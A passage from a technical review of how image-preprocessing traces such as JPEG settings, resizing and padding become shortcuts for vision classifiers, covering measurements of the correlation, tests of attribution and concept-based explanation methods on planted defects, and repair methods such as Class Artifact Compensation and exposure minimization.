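V = √(χ² / (n × m))

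Here χ² is the sum of (observed − expected)²/expected over all cells of the table, n is the number of images, and m is the number of classes or the number of settings, whichever is smaller, minus one. If 60 of 100 dog pictures and 40 of 100 boat pictures have quality 75 and the rest have quality 95, every expected count is 50, so χ² is 4 × 10²/50 = 8 and V is √(8/200) = 0.2.

V was 0.047 for the standard ImageNet with 1,000 classes and 0.067 for the larger version with about 21,000 classes. In the example with dogs and boats, 0.047 would correspond to a split of roughly 52 to 48. In a table with many classes, though, a few classes can have much stronger links even when the average is low.

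Random variation alone makes V positive in a table with many small cells, so some of this association would occur by chance. If the settings were unrelated to the classes, V would be about 0.028 with 1,000 classes and 1.28 million images, and about 0.039 with 21,841 classes and 14.2 million images. Unless the team corrected for this, the real associations are weaker than the reported values, but the larger collection probably still has the stronger one.

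Released models of four designs were all more sensitive to processing when trained on the larger collection, which fits the team's hypothesis. But that collection also has more images and many more classes, some of which may differ only in fine detail, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the correlation.

The network trained at p = 0 could barely predict the JPEG setting, whereas one trained on ordinary ImageNet did better. The researchers take this as a sign that the natural correlation has an effect, but the p = 0 images had also been randomly recompressed, which works like augmentation and may teach a network to ignore compression. The retraining experiment therefore doesn't settle how much the natural correlation matters. Comparisons between different values of p avoid this problem because all of those images were recompressed.

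Another of the team's experiments raises the same doubt. They trained a network on images from the generator Stable Diffusion, all saved with one high-quality JPEG setting so that compression could not correlate with class. The network was still about as sensitive as one trained on real photographs, with distraction scores of 2.0 percentage points for compression and 6.1 for resizing. The researchers suggest that the generator reproduces the traces in its training photographs, including their link to content, but they did not measure such a link in the generated images. A simpler possibility is that networks become somewhat sensitive to fine detail whenever that detail helps them recognise objects and nothing in training counteracts the sensitivity.

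### Models trained on captions

Many encoders learn from captions instead of class labels, so the team also looked for correlations in Re-LAION-2B, a collection of captioned web images. About 40 million of its files record camera settings. They grouped the captions into 6,238 topics and found that the settings differed clearly between topics. For example, football pictures tend to have longer focal lengths than pictures of plots of land, since photographers stand far from the players.

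They then selected three sets of 6.4 million images each. The first was a random sample, with a Cramér's V of 0.255 between topic and the combination of camera maker, aperture, exposure and ISO. For the second, they took images from the 40 most frequent topics for each combination, which raised V to 0.396. For the third, they evened out the topics within each combination, which lowered V to 0.166. These values are not comparable with ImageNet's, because they describe camera settings and are based on different categories.

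The team trained a ResNet-50 on each set to match images with their captions. The network trained on the set with the strongest correlation was the most affected by camera type and the worst at recognising objects. The one trained on the set with the weakest correlation was the best at recognising objects and tended to be the least affected by camera type. Two other network designs gave similar results. How well the features predicted camera settings did not follow a clear pattern, so these results are better evidence of an effect on recognition than of a change in how much camera information the features contain.

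This experiment is less controlled than the one with JPEG settings because the researchers chose different photographs for each set instead of reprocessing the same ones. They report that common topics remained common in all three sets, but the sets could still differ in variety or difficulty, which might affect recognition directly.

### Reducing the sensitivity

The team tried two remedies on networks without any planted correlation, starting with stronger augmentation during training. Random blurring made a ResNet-50 less sensitive to processing but had little effect on its sensitivity to cameras. Combining blur with random colour changes and conversion to grey reduced both sensitivities considerably.

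The second remedy works on a finished encoder. It adds a linear layer that transforms the encoder's features, and trains it against a classifier that tries to predict the JPEG setting from them. The procedure alternates between two steps:

1. Train the classifier to predict the JPEG setting, with the added layer fixed.
2. Train the added layer, with the classifier fixed, to make the classifier's predictions as uncertain as possible. The layer must also keep each image's features close to the originals and push apart the features of images that share a setting.

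The researchers repeated the two steps ten times. The encoder itself does not change, which makes the method much cheaper than retraining. For a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet, the results were as follows, with distraction scores in percentage points:

| Measure | No remedy | Augmentation | Added layer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the JPEG setting (chance 16.7%) | 37.3% | 30.7% | 31.2% | 24.7% |
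| Predicting the resizing (chance 33.3%) | 63.4% | 53.1% | 56.1% | 46.9% |
| Distraction by compression | 2.7 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Distraction by resizing | 4.2 | 1.8 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
| Distraction by camera type | 3.5 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Recognising objects | 78.2% | 77.3% | 77.2% | 76.5% |

Although the added layer was trained using only JPEG settings, it also reduced the influence of resizing and camera type. Similarly, a planted JPEG correlation increased sensitivity to all three. By contrast, an earlier study cited in *Invisible Shortcuts* found that suppressing one visible shortcut made networks rely more on others. The difference may be that compression, resizing and camera traces depend on the same fine detail, while visible cues such as backgrounds and watermarks do not.

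The remedies lowered this network's accuracy by 0.9 to 1.7 percentage points, a small but consistent loss, although the paper says they don't sacrifice performance. On released encoders, the added layer kept recognition accuracy the same or improved it slightly. The traces remain partly readable after both remedies, so a later classifier could still learn to use them.

Reduced sensitivity to processing traces might also help a network classify unfamiliar images. After training with the stronger augmentation, the ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 26.4% to 30.0% on sketches of ImageNet objects, and from 34.5% to 37.7% on ImageNet-R, which includes paintings and other renditions. These gains are only weak evidence that the reduced sensitivity helped, because random colour changes and conversion to greyscale prepare a network for sketches and paintings anyway.

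The results for the added layer are more informative because the layer targets only JPEG settings. It improved many released encoders on such images, with the largest gains for those most sensitive to processing, but it sometimes made less sensitive encoders, such as DINOv2, worse. A developer would therefore need to measure an encoder's sensitivity before deciding whether to add the layer.

### When the trace is useful

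Sensitivity to fine detail can help detect AI-generated images. The researchers applied a nearest-neighbour classifier to their networks' features to separate real images from generated ones. The ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet was right 57.3% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. The networks trained with JPEG correlations of p = 50% and p = 100% did noticeably better, although their training did not involve generated images. The team suggests that CLIP's features work well for this task partly because CLIP is also sensitive to processing.

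However, the higher scores might not come entirely from traces of generation. If the real and generated images in this test differed in file format, as in the datasets that Grommelt and colleagues audited, a network trained to notice compression would have an advantage because it could tell them apart by compression alone. Repeating the comparison with all the test images saved in the same format would show how much of the improvement remains.

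## Tests of explanation methods on defects planted in advance

Researchers gave each ImageNet class its own JPEG setting to learn how networks respond to such a cue. Planting a defect can also test the tools that developers use to search for defects. Attribution maps led Lapuschkin and colleagues to the padded borders on aeroplane photographs, but one success doesn't show how many defects the maps miss or how often they point to something harmless. Researchers need models with known defects to count both kinds of error.

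### Building a model with a known defect

A typical test has four steps:

1. Add an artifact, such as a text tag, to the training images of one class and train a model on them.
2. Run an intervention test to confirm that the model uses the artifact.
3. Apply the explanation method and check whether its output, or a person looking at that output, identifies the artifact.
4. Repeat the analysis on a clean model. If the method points to the artifact there too, it has raised a false alarm.

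The intervention test is necessary because networks don't always learn what researchers plant. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (2026) describes sound classifiers trained on recordings with a misleading background context. Most did worse when the context was removed, but removing it made no significant difference for the pairing of dogs and clocks. An explanation method would therefore be correct to find no reliance on the context in that classifier.

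Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, used a "spurious score" to confirm their planted defects. They added the planted signal to images that lacked it and that the model had assigned to another class. The score is the fraction of these images that the model then assigned to the signal's class, so 180 out of 200 gives 0.90. They called a model defective if it scored above 0.85, and clean if it scored below 0.1 for every signal and class.

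A high score shows that the artifact can change the model's answer, but the model may still use other features. Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) addressed this problem in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* by relabelling bird photographs at random and then adding an artifact to every photograph with one of the two labels. The birds no longer predicted the label, so a network that ignored the artifact would be right about half the time and would have less than a one in 10⁴⁰ chance of reaching 95% on 200 test photographs. A network that scores this high is therefore almost certainly using the artifact. The test is less realistic, though, because with a real shortcut, other features also predict the label.

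### Tags, stripes and blur

Adebayo and colleagues used X-rays of children's hands at five stages of development, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They planted a hospital tag (the letters "MGH"), a pair of vertical stripes, or a blur in the background.

The tests covered attribution maps, concept scores and rankings of training images. The attribution maps came from four gradient-based methods: the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. SmoothGrad averages the gradients of noisy copies of an image. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a black image to the real one. Guided backpropagation discards negative values on the way back through the network.

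To compare maps, the researchers used structural similarity, a score for how alike two images look. Identical images score 1 and random ones close to 0. They treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. The hand X-rays gave these results:

| Maps compared | Tag: three other methods | Tag: guided backpropagation | Blur: three other methods | Blur: guided backpropagation |
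|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defective model on images with the signal, against an ideal map marking only the signal | 0.65–0.67 | 0.81 | 0.19–0.21 | 0.13 |
| Defective against clean model, on ordinary images | 0.35–0.39 | 0.75 | 0.24–0.29 | 0.64 |
| Defective against clean model, on images with the signal | 0.51–0.55 | 0.68 | 0.47–0.49 | 0.51 |
| Clean model on images with the signal, against the ideal map | 0.46–0.56 | 0.61 | – | – |

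The maps highlighted the tag when the image contained it. But the clean models' maps also resembled the ideal map, although those models ignored the tag. On the dog photographs, the two kinds of map were almost impossible to tell apart, with scores of 0.71 to 0.88 for the defective models and 0.73 to 0.81 for the clean ones. A developer who saw the tag highlighted could not have known which kind of model produced the map.

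The comparison on ordinary images simulates a developer who doesn't know about the tag and examines images without it. If the two models' maps are very similar, the developer has nothing unusual to notice. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not have alerted anyone, but only the scores for guided backpropagation clearly support this. With the other methods, the two models' maps differed considerably. Maps from two clean networks would also differ somewhat, but the study didn't measure that difference. Developers also seldom have a clean version of the model for comparison.

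For the blur, the maps barely resembled the ideal. The exact scores are uncertain because another table in the same appendix gives higher ones, 0.49 to 0.92, for what seems to be the same comparison. The study's text matches the lower scores.

Someone must name a property before a concept score can be computed. TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) collects images with that property and trains a linear classifier to separate their features from those of other images. It then measures how the model's score for a class changes as the features move in the direction the classifier found. With the tag or the stripes as the named property, TCAV distinguished defective models from clean ones and raised fewer false alarms than the maps did, but it failed on the blur. When the researchers supplied only anatomical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, a significance test showed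 no difference between the models.

Some explanation methods rank training images by the estimated change in the loss on one test image if each training image had been given more weight. If the test image has a tag, the top-ranked images for a defective model tend to have tags too. But to find the defect this way, the developer has to choose a tagged test image and then notice the tags in the top-ranked images. One common quality check measures the share of top-ranked images that belong to the test image's class. This share was higher in defective models than in clean ones, so the check could make the defective models look better.

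### What 200 people concluded from the explanations

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Answers ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The researchers warned one randomly chosen group that the model might rely on spurious signals and told the other group nothing. These are the median answers:

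| Explanation shown | Clean model, no warning | Clean model, warning | Defective model, no warning | Defective model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad maps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Ranked training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Only people who had both a warning and TCAV scores were inclined to reject the defective model. The researchers conclude that none of the methods works for someone who doesn't know what to look for.

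That judgement may be slightly harsh. Without a warning, people who saw maps or TCAV scores rated the defective model one point lower than the clean one, and one point lower than people who saw no explanation rated it. Their lukewarm median rating of 3 might be enough to make a team investigate. But people who received a warning and no explanation rated the defective model one point higher than the clean one, so a one-point difference between medians is weak evidence.

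### Why a map shows a tag better than a blur

Relevance maps highlight small cues more strongly than large ones, partly because a large cue's relevance is spread over more pixels. If a cue covers a fraction f of the image and receives a share s of the relevance, its pixels are on average s/f times as bright as the average pixel in the map. A tag that covers 1% of an X-ray and receives half the relevance is 50 times as bright as average. A blurred background that receives the same share but covers 70% of a photograph is only about 0.7 times as bright as average, so it looks less important than the rest of the image. For a cue that covers the whole image, the ratio is always 1, whether or not the model uses the cue, because all the relevance falls within the image.

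This makes padding one of the easier artifacts to find. If the bars fill 15% of the input, as in the 4:3 photograph cropped to 227 pixels, and the model relies on nothing else, they would be nearly seven times as bright as the average for the explanation map. Compression, resizing and per-image normalisation are harder to find because they change pixels across the whole image. If a network detects the compression setting from a dog's fur, the map highlights the dog, as it would if the network were recognising the animal.

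Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks to tell apart similar birds, using random labels and one of five artifacts: a blur, a change of brightness, a shift in hue, noise or a watermark. Because the labels were random, a network could predict them reliably only from the artifact. About 70 of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy, so their explanation maps should have placed almost all relevance in the altered area. No method did this consistently. The best was SHAP, which estimates the contribution of each part of an image by hiding many different combinations of parts. It placed 69% of the relevance in the altered area on average, compared with 40% for a random map.

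SHAP worked best on watermarks, and better on large ones than on small ones, but developers need the most help with cues they can't see. The maps also showed the presence of a watermark better than its absence, although a network can use either. A classifier that used the absence of a padded bar to predict a class might therefore produce a map that looks normal.

Local cues can be quite easy to find under favourable conditions. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), researchers pasted a coloured square into the corner of some dog pictures and trained a network at each of 17 proportions of marked dogs, from none to all. Their method, which traces a prediction back to regions of the training images, highlighted the square more strongly as the proportion grew. However, they applied it to ship pictures with the same square, so they had already chosen the images that would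 expose the problem.

### Simulated dust, hue, lens and sensor faults

*Protecting Publicly Available Data With Machine Learning Shortcuts* (Müller, Burgert and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier test with cues that resemble faults in data collection. The group simulated dust on the lens, a slight colour change, a distortion around the border, and a faint colour pattern like that of a faulty sensor, and paired each variant of a fault with one class. It wanted cues that are hard to find because its main aim was to make online photographs useless to companies that scrape them for training data.

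The researchers trained networks on the altered images and tested them on clean ones. They also measured how much each network's maps differed from those of a clean network on the same images. Two clean networks never produce quite the same maps, so the researchers included a second clean network as a control.

| Fault in the training images | Accuracy on clean chest X-rays | Accuracy on clean ImageNette photographs | SmoothGrad: distance from clean maps | Grad-CAM: distance from clean maps |
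|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 93.7% | 87.2% | 7.5 | 0.7 |
| Dust | 35.8% | 88.1% | 9.1 | 1.5 |
| Hue | 34.1% | 47.5% | 8.4 | 0.8 |
| Lens | 35.0% | 84.2% | 8.1 | 0.8 |
| Sensor | 33.7% | 40.4% | 15.9 | 2.6 |

On the X-rays, which have three classes, every fault reduced the network's accuracy to chance. On ImageNette, a small set of ordinary photographs, dust did not reduce accuracy, which again shows that a network may not use a planted cue.

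Only the sensor pattern clearly changed the maps. The SmoothGrad distances for the other faults lie within the control's spread of about 2.3, although dust stood out somewhat with Grad-CAM. The hue and lens results support the claim in the paper's abstract that such shortcuts are difficult to detect, but the sensor results support the claim in its conclusion that explanation methods can indicate them. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the distances cover only the X-rays or all four datasets.

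These results don't fully fit the rule that local cues are easier to find. The sensor pattern stood out most even though it covers the whole picture, and the lens effect hardly registered even though it appears only at the border. A repeating pattern can show up in a map as a texture even when no region is brighter than the rest. JPEG's block grid might do the same in images of one size, but it would be harder to recognise in images resized from different original sizes, because its spacing would vary.

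### Maps that highlight a harmless watermark

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) report the newest evidence on false alarms in their paper *Feature salience*. They re-created the watermark problem with three training sets of cat and dog images. In the first set, 80% of the dog images and 20% of the cat images had a translucent watermark. In the second, half of each did, and in the third, none did. They trained 25 networks on each set.

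The networks trained on the unbalanced set had an AUC of 0.92 on pictures similar to that set and 0.79 on pictures where the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs, so they had learned to rely on the watermark. Networks trained on the balanced set scored about 0.89 on both.

The team then applied five attribution methods, including LRP with the settings from the horse study. In all the networks, whatever their training set, the watermark's area received about twice the average relevance when the watermark was present and about the average when it was absent. The watermark's presence explained 45 to 67% of the variation in the area's relevance, while whether the training set was unbalanced or balanced explained 2 to 3%. A simple edge filter, which involves no network, highlighted the watermark similarly.

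Even an arbitrary choice in the input pipeline, such as how brightness is encoded, can change what a map highlights. When the team stored the same pictures with high numbers for dark pixels, networks trained on them were about as accurate as before. But with some methods, including one of the two LRP rules, the watermark lowered the area's relevance instead of raising it.

Not all of this should be counted as false alarm. The team used absolute values, which don't show whether the watermark counted for or against a class. The watermark also affected the outputs of networks trained without watermarks, whose scores on the unbalanced test pictures fell from 0.90 to 0.85 when it appeared. A network from the balanced set may process the watermark to recognise the animal underneath. A map that highlights the watermark could then be accurate and still mislead a developer who assumes that every highlighted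 watermark is a shortcut.

Clark and colleagues also tested a cue that had no specific location in the image. They darkened half of the animal pictures and lightened half of the vehicle pictures, then trained networks that received hue, lightness and saturation as separate channels. The networks' AUC was 0.97, but fell to 0.64 when lightness was no longer associated with either class. Four of the five explanation methods gave lightness a share of the relevance that depended mainly on the test picture's brightness, whether or not the shortcut was present. Giving such a cue its own channel in the map was evidently not enough to expose it. Per-image normalisation can cause similar shifts in brightness.

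### ICON: dividing up what a layer encodes

Concept-based methods can test for a cue that has no specific location in the image, as long as the cue can be named. However, they can mislead when the cue is correlated with the class being predicted. Suppose an artifact appears on 90% of the melanomas in a test collection and on nothing else. A network that recognises melanoma perfectly and ignores the artifact still has features that predict the artifact very well, because guessing that the artifact is present whenever the image shows a melanoma is nearly always right.

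Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, planted a defect in a dataset of 24,536 skin images. They pasted the dark rim of a microscope lens into 0% to 90% of the melanoma images, in steps of 10 percentage points, and trained one network at each of the ten levels. To confirm that the artifact affected the networks, they compared each network's accuracy on test images with and without it. The gap grew from 0.2 percentage points when 10% of the melanoma training images had the rim to 7.0 when 90% did.

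They then examined the clean network, which was trained on data without the artifact, using test collections in which the correlation between melanoma and the artifact rose from 0.30 to 0.94. A linear probe still gave the artifact up to 12% of the total importance, and this share rose with the correlation. Two methods based on concept activation vectors also gave the artifact substantial importance throughout. ICON always gave it less than 1% in the last two layers.

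The same thing happened with a timestamp that appeared in no training set. For a network that had learned the microscope shortcut, one of the concept-vector methods assigned the timestamp between 0.5 and 11%, depending on the test collection, while ICON again stayed below 1%.

ICON considers all the named concepts together. The auditor runs labelled images through the network and records the features at one layer. A table of concepts lists, for each image, which artifacts it contains and the correct diagnosis. After rescaling every column to zero mean and unit variance, the method works as follows:

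1. Find a weighted sum of the concepts and a weighted sum of the features that vary together as strongly as possible. Statisticians call this partial least squares.
2. Subtract what each sum accounts for from its own table, and look for the next pair in the remainder. Stop when a new pair adds less than 1% to the association between the tables.
3. For each pair, calculate what share of the layer's total variance the concepts explain.
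4. Divide that share among the concepts. Add them to a regression one at a time, starting with the one that has the largest weight, and credit each with the extra variance it explains.
5. Add up each concept's credits over all pairs. The rest of the variance is unexplained, so the credits and the remainder always total 100%.

The fourth step removes the false alarms. For example, a layer might have a single feature, and melanoma and the artifact might have a correlation of 0.8 across the images. If the feature's correlation with melanoma in a clean network is 0.9, its correlation with the artifact is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, only because melanoma and the artifact occur together. Considered alone, the artifact appears to explain 0.72² = 52% of the feature's variance. ICON credits melanoma first, with 0.9² = 81%. The artifact explains nothing more, so ICON credits it with zero and leaves 19% unexplained.

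This rule can also hide a real shortcut. If the feature's correlations are 0.90 with melanoma and 0.85 with the artifact, a regression gives them weights of 0.61 and 0.36, so both matter. ICON still assigns 81% to melanoma and only about 5% to the artifact. Rane and colleagues chose the rule to reduce false alarms. In their test, ICON detected a growing shortcut, with the artifact's share at the output rising from about 0% in the clean network to 43% in the most affected one. But the correlation in the test images was only 0.30, which makes the problem much milder.

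ICON assumes that features encode concepts linearly, and it can't discover a concept that nobody supplied. A high unexplained share is meant to indicate missing concepts, but the share was about 80% or more in every hidden layer of both the clean network and one with the shortcut, so a high value is only weak evidence that a concept is missing.

As with OSCAR, a developer could supply ICON with each image's original width, file format and JPEG quality as named concepts, but nobody seems to have tested it on such cues.

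### Two replies in defence of explanation methods

Lapuschkin and colleagues argue that clustering maps over a whole dataset reveals strategies that are not visible in single maps. Their discovery of the padded borders supports this, since they had not planted the defect and had missed it by eye.

Combining maps doesn't remove a bias that they all share. When Clark and colleagues extracted the main pattern from the maps of all the watermarked test pictures, the watermark was clearly visible even for networks trained without watermarks. Clustering could therefore produce a "watermark group" for such a network. In the horse study, though, the neural network's maps formed a single group despite the watermarks.

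The more serious problem is that explanation methods can miss a planted defect. Anders and colleagues planted colour as a cue in pictures of handwritten digits. Colouring all the test digits confused the resulting models, which confirms that they used the cue, but clustering did not reveal it for some of these models.

The other reply is that a map only has to suggest a hypothesis, which an intervention then tests. Rane and colleagues did this with a network that predicted binge drinking from brain scans with 60.0% accuracy. ICON suggested that the network might be using the participants' sex. They then retrained it on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated, and its accuracy fell to 53.3%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

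Screening can keep the number of interventions manageable. *UNMASK* (2026), a method for text classifiers, starts with examples where a suspected cue is present but the label it suggests is wrong. It checks whether the model predicts that label more often in these examples than when the cue is absent, and creates edited examples only for cues that pass this test. For padding, a developer could take photographs without aeroplanes and compare how often the classifier predicts "aeroplane" with and without smooth blue bars. If the rates were 6% and 2% in two groups of 1,000, the difference would be very unlikely to arise by chance. But the photographs with bars might also show more birds, which could explain the difference, so the developer would still need to edit the bars to test their effect.

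This reply deals well with false alarms, where the only loss is the time spent testing them. It doesn't help with a defect that never appears in a map, because nobody then forms a hypothesis to test. The evidence therefore supports using maps to look for padding and other visible, local cues, but not relying on them to find traces of compression, resizing or normalisation.

For preprocessing artifacts, developers have a better source of hypotheses in the pipeline's own code. A hospital tag can take any form and appear anywhere in an image, but the code lists every operation the pipeline performs, so developers can test each one by intervention whether or not an attribution map highlights its effects. For anyone who does use maps, Zhou and colleagues sensibly suggest first trying the chosen method on a model with a planted defect. For preprocessing, that would mean planting a compression or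 resizing trace as well as a watermark.

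## Repairing a defect and checking the revised model

A developer who suspects a preprocessing artifact has to find out whether the model uses it, choose a repair, and then check that the revised model no longer depends on it. The defects a team finds depend on how it searches.

### How developers use explanations at work

Bhatt and colleagues found in 2020 that engineers use explanation tools mainly for debugging and model development. Kaur and colleagues observed that data scientists often trust these tools too much and misuse them. *Do We Care About Personalization and Explainability?* (2026), an interview study of engineers who build news recommendation systems, cites both findings.

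*Position* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners with direct experience of explanation methods. Eighteen had used them for debugging, and 24 had used feature attribution, the family that includes attribution maps. Eighteen had picked their method because it was easy to implement or well documented, while ten mentioned rigorous research behind it. Fifteen did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and eight either never checked whether it reflected the model or assumed that it did. Still, 26 said the methods had helped them moderately or significantly. The sample is small, and people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), based on interviews with people who work on language models, also lists judging the quality of explanations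 among the main challenges.

Developers interviewed for *Industry Practitioners Perspectives on AI Model Quality* (2024) described collecting "bad cases", such as irrelevant search results, and using explanations to find the cause. This works for ordinary errors, but a shortcut that holds in both the training and test images produces correct answers, so it generates few bad cases. Developers therefore have to look for preprocessing artifacts in the inputs, without waiting for wrong predictions.

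### An order of work

No published study seems to have tested a complete procedure for this. The order below starts with the checks that need no trained model.

1. Save the exact array that enters the network, reverse the normalisation, and look at a few dozen images from each class. This costs almost nothing and reveals bars, bad crops and wrong colours. It misses whatever people can't see, such as compression settings.
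2. Train control classifiers on file properties and on the texture of the final array. These are small models, so they are cheap. They cover only the properties that someone thought to include, and they show a correlation without showing that the main model uses it.
3. Train a copy of the network on the borders alone, or on images with the centre masked. Each mask costs a training run. Accuracy above chance means that the visible part predicts the label, but the reason could be real scenery at the edge of the picture.
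4. Compute attribution maps for the main model and cluster them class by class. The computer needs one forward and one backward pass per image, and a person then has to look through the groups. Traces that cover the whole image are easy to miss.
5. Run intervention tests, removing the suspected trace from some images and inserting it into others. Each version costs one pass over the test images. Scores may change merely because the edited images look unfamiliar to the network.
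6. Change the pipeline, or break the link between the trace and the label.
7. Retrain several times with different starting weights. This is usually the most expensive step, and a single run could mistake luck for a repair.
8. Repeat the first five steps with the new pipeline and the new model.

In the third step, the mask has to be applied before any per-image normalisation, because normalising first would carry information about the centre into the border pixels. The mask's shape can also reveal the answer, as when a shoe is covered exactly along its outline, leaving a shoe-shaped hole.

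Testing the existing model on masked images takes less computation than training a new one. Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, used two sets of test images, one showing only the object and the other only the shortcut. The difference in accuracy between the two sets indicates which the model relies on more. Unlike training on the borders, which shows what a network could learn from them, this test shows what a particular network has learned. However, the masked images may be unlike anything that network has seen.

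In the fourth step, the most distinct group of maps can be harmless. When Anders and colleagues clustered the maps of ImageNet's "swimming trunks" class at an intermediate layer of a network, the two groups that stood out most contained valid pictures of swimming trunks. The third contained men's bare upper bodies, which the researchers counted as a shortcut. In the "mountain bike" class, however, the images in the most distinct group had a grey border and a watermark.

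### Changing the step or randomising it

If the pipeline created the trace, changing the pipeline removes the cause. A team could crop photographs instead of padding them. The team then has to retrain the network, because weights fitted to padded images may not suit cropped ones, and make the same change wherever the model is in use. A new setting can also leave a new trace or fail to remove the old one, as when resizing mammograms to a common size left a difference in texture.

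When every available setting of a preprocessing step leaves some trace in the images, the pipeline can choose the setting at random for each training image, regardless of class, so that the trace doesn't predict the label. It might randomise the padding colour, the interpolation rule or the JPEG quality.

Anders and colleagues give clear evidence, using pictures of handwritten digits, that breaking the link between an artifact and a class can repair a network. For each of the ten digits, they made a training set in which 20% of that digit's pictures were coloured and all other pictures were white, so any coloured picture was certain to show that digit. The networks scored about 99% on test pictures with the same pattern, but some fell to about 10%, the level expected from guessing, when every test picture was coloured. The researchers then continued the training with 20% of the pictures in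 every class coloured. Afterwards, all the networks did almost as well on the fully coloured test set as on the ordinary one.

Randomising preprocessing can only break links that the pipeline controls. Padding bars of a random colour still reveal a photograph's orientation. A random interpolation rule doesn't restore the detail missing from a small original, and recompressing a file doesn't erase the traces of its first compression.

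### Removing an artifact's direction from a layer

The third option is to edit the model and leave the data alone. Anders and colleagues call their method Class Artifact Compensation. It assumes that the artifact shifts the features in a layer in one consistent direction, which a developer can estimate from examples:

1. Collect images of one class with the artifact and images of the same class without it.
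2. Run both groups through the network and record the features at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the groups apart. Its weights, scaled to length 1, give the artifact's direction, v.
4. Replace each image's features x with

x′ = x + (v·z − v·x) v

Here z is the average of a reference group, and v·x measures how far the features x extend along v, the artifact's direction. The formula sets this amount to the reference group's average and leaves everything at right angles to v unchanged.

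Suppose a layer has two features and v is (0.6, 0.8). An image with a padded border has the features (4, 7), so v·x is 2.4 + 5.6 = 8. If v·x averages 3 for images without the border, the formula subtracts 5 times v and gives (1, 3). This changes both features and removes any useful information that lies along v together with the artifact.

The projective version of the method uses clean images as the reference group, as in this example. It acts as a filter inside the finished network, without retraining. The augmentative version uses images with the artifact as the reference group, so it adds the artifact. It applies the formula to randomly chosen images of all classes while the later layers continue training. The network learns to ignore the artifact for the same reason as in the experiment with coloured digits, but the extra training takes more computing.

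The researchers also tried augmentation directly on the pixels of ImageNet photographs. They trained a network for ten extra rounds while cutting artifacts out of some pictures and pasting them into others, and compared it with a network trained for equally long on unaltered pictures. When they pasted a jigsaw-puzzle pattern onto every test picture, the comparison network's accuracy collapsed, while the network trained with augmentation was right about half the time. Augmentation also helped with Chinese characters found on pictures of cartons. A watermark from pictures of garbage trucks barely affected either network, so augmentation made little difference there.

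The gains from augmenting features inside the network look much larger, but the test was easier. The researchers added the estimated direction to the features rather than pasting artifacts into pictures, and the network had just been trained to ignore that direction.

Most tests of the projective version add the artifact's direction to a layer's activations and then project it out. These tests are weak because the projection deletes whatever lies along that direction, so it is almost bound to succeed. In one collection of skin images, for example, coloured plasters appear only beside one kind of harmless mole. Adding the plaster direction at an early layer lowered the average probability of the correct diagnosis from 0.97 to 0.30, and the projection brought it back to 0.96. This result is better evidence that the projection does little harm to ordinary images than that it removes the influence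 of real plasters. However, attribution maps of three pictures with real plasters do show less relevance on the plasters after projection at a deeper layer.

Tests that change or use real pictures are more informative. On coloured digits, the projection improved average accuracy, whereas projecting out a random direction made the network much worse. On face images, the researchers tried to remove a classifier's reliance on shirt collars as a sign that a person was male. At the deepest layer tested, the projection corrected the predictions for 8.4% of the misclassified men and 3.1% of the misclassified women, but it also introduced errors for 0.4% of the men and 0.9% of the women whom the classifier had got right. Overall accuracy fell because the classifier had originally been right 94.0% of the time, so there were far more correct predictions to spoil than errors to fix.

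Some loss is expected because collars predict the label in that collection. But the researchers had estimated the direction only from pictures of men, and for some women the projection suppressed the eyes and hairline instead of the collar.

A similar problem arose with rounded picture corners in the ImageNet class "stole". Every example showed the same person in the same blue stole, so the estimated direction mixed the corners with the garment. Developers can avoid this for a preprocessing artifact by running the same photographs through the pipeline with and without the suspected step, so that the two groups differ only in the step's effects.

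### Suppressing what the approved images don't use

Class Artifact Compensation needs examples of a known artifact. In *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks*, Linhardt, Müller and Montavon (2023) consider a developer who has no such examples. The developer receives a network that someone else trained, checks its attribution maps on a small set of images and approves every map. The network may still rely on an artifact that is missing from those images.

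In one of their experiments, 70% of the training pictures of the digit 8 had a three-pixel mark in the corner. The developer's pictures had no marks, so the maps of those pictures could not highlight one. When the researchers put the mark on every test digit, the network lost about 30% of its accuracy. Approving the maps therefore doesn't rule out a hidden shortcut, even if every map is accurate and the developer reads them perfectly. The researchers simulated the approval, so the experiment doesn't measure how well people judge maps.

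Their remedy, Explanation-Guided Exposure Minimization, weakens the parts of the network that the approved images hardly use. It multiplies the output of each neuron by

c = m / (m + λ)

where m is the average of the neuron's squared output over the approved images and λ sets the strength. With λ = 1, a neuron that responds to horses and has an m of 9 keeps 90% of its output. A neuron that responds to watermarks, with an m of 0.01 because the approved images have no watermarks, keeps about 1%.

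The researchers derive this rule by keeping the network's explanations close to the originals while making the network less sensitive to everything else. The simplified rule uses only the neurons' outputs, so the maps are useful mainly for deciding which images to approve. Because a single neuron may respond to both a horse and a watermark, a second version applies the rule to combinations of neurons found with principal component analysis.

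Linhardt and colleagues chose the strongest setting that cost no more than about 5% of accuracy on the approved kind of data. They could not tune it on the artifact itself, since the developer isn't supposed to know about it. The results varied:

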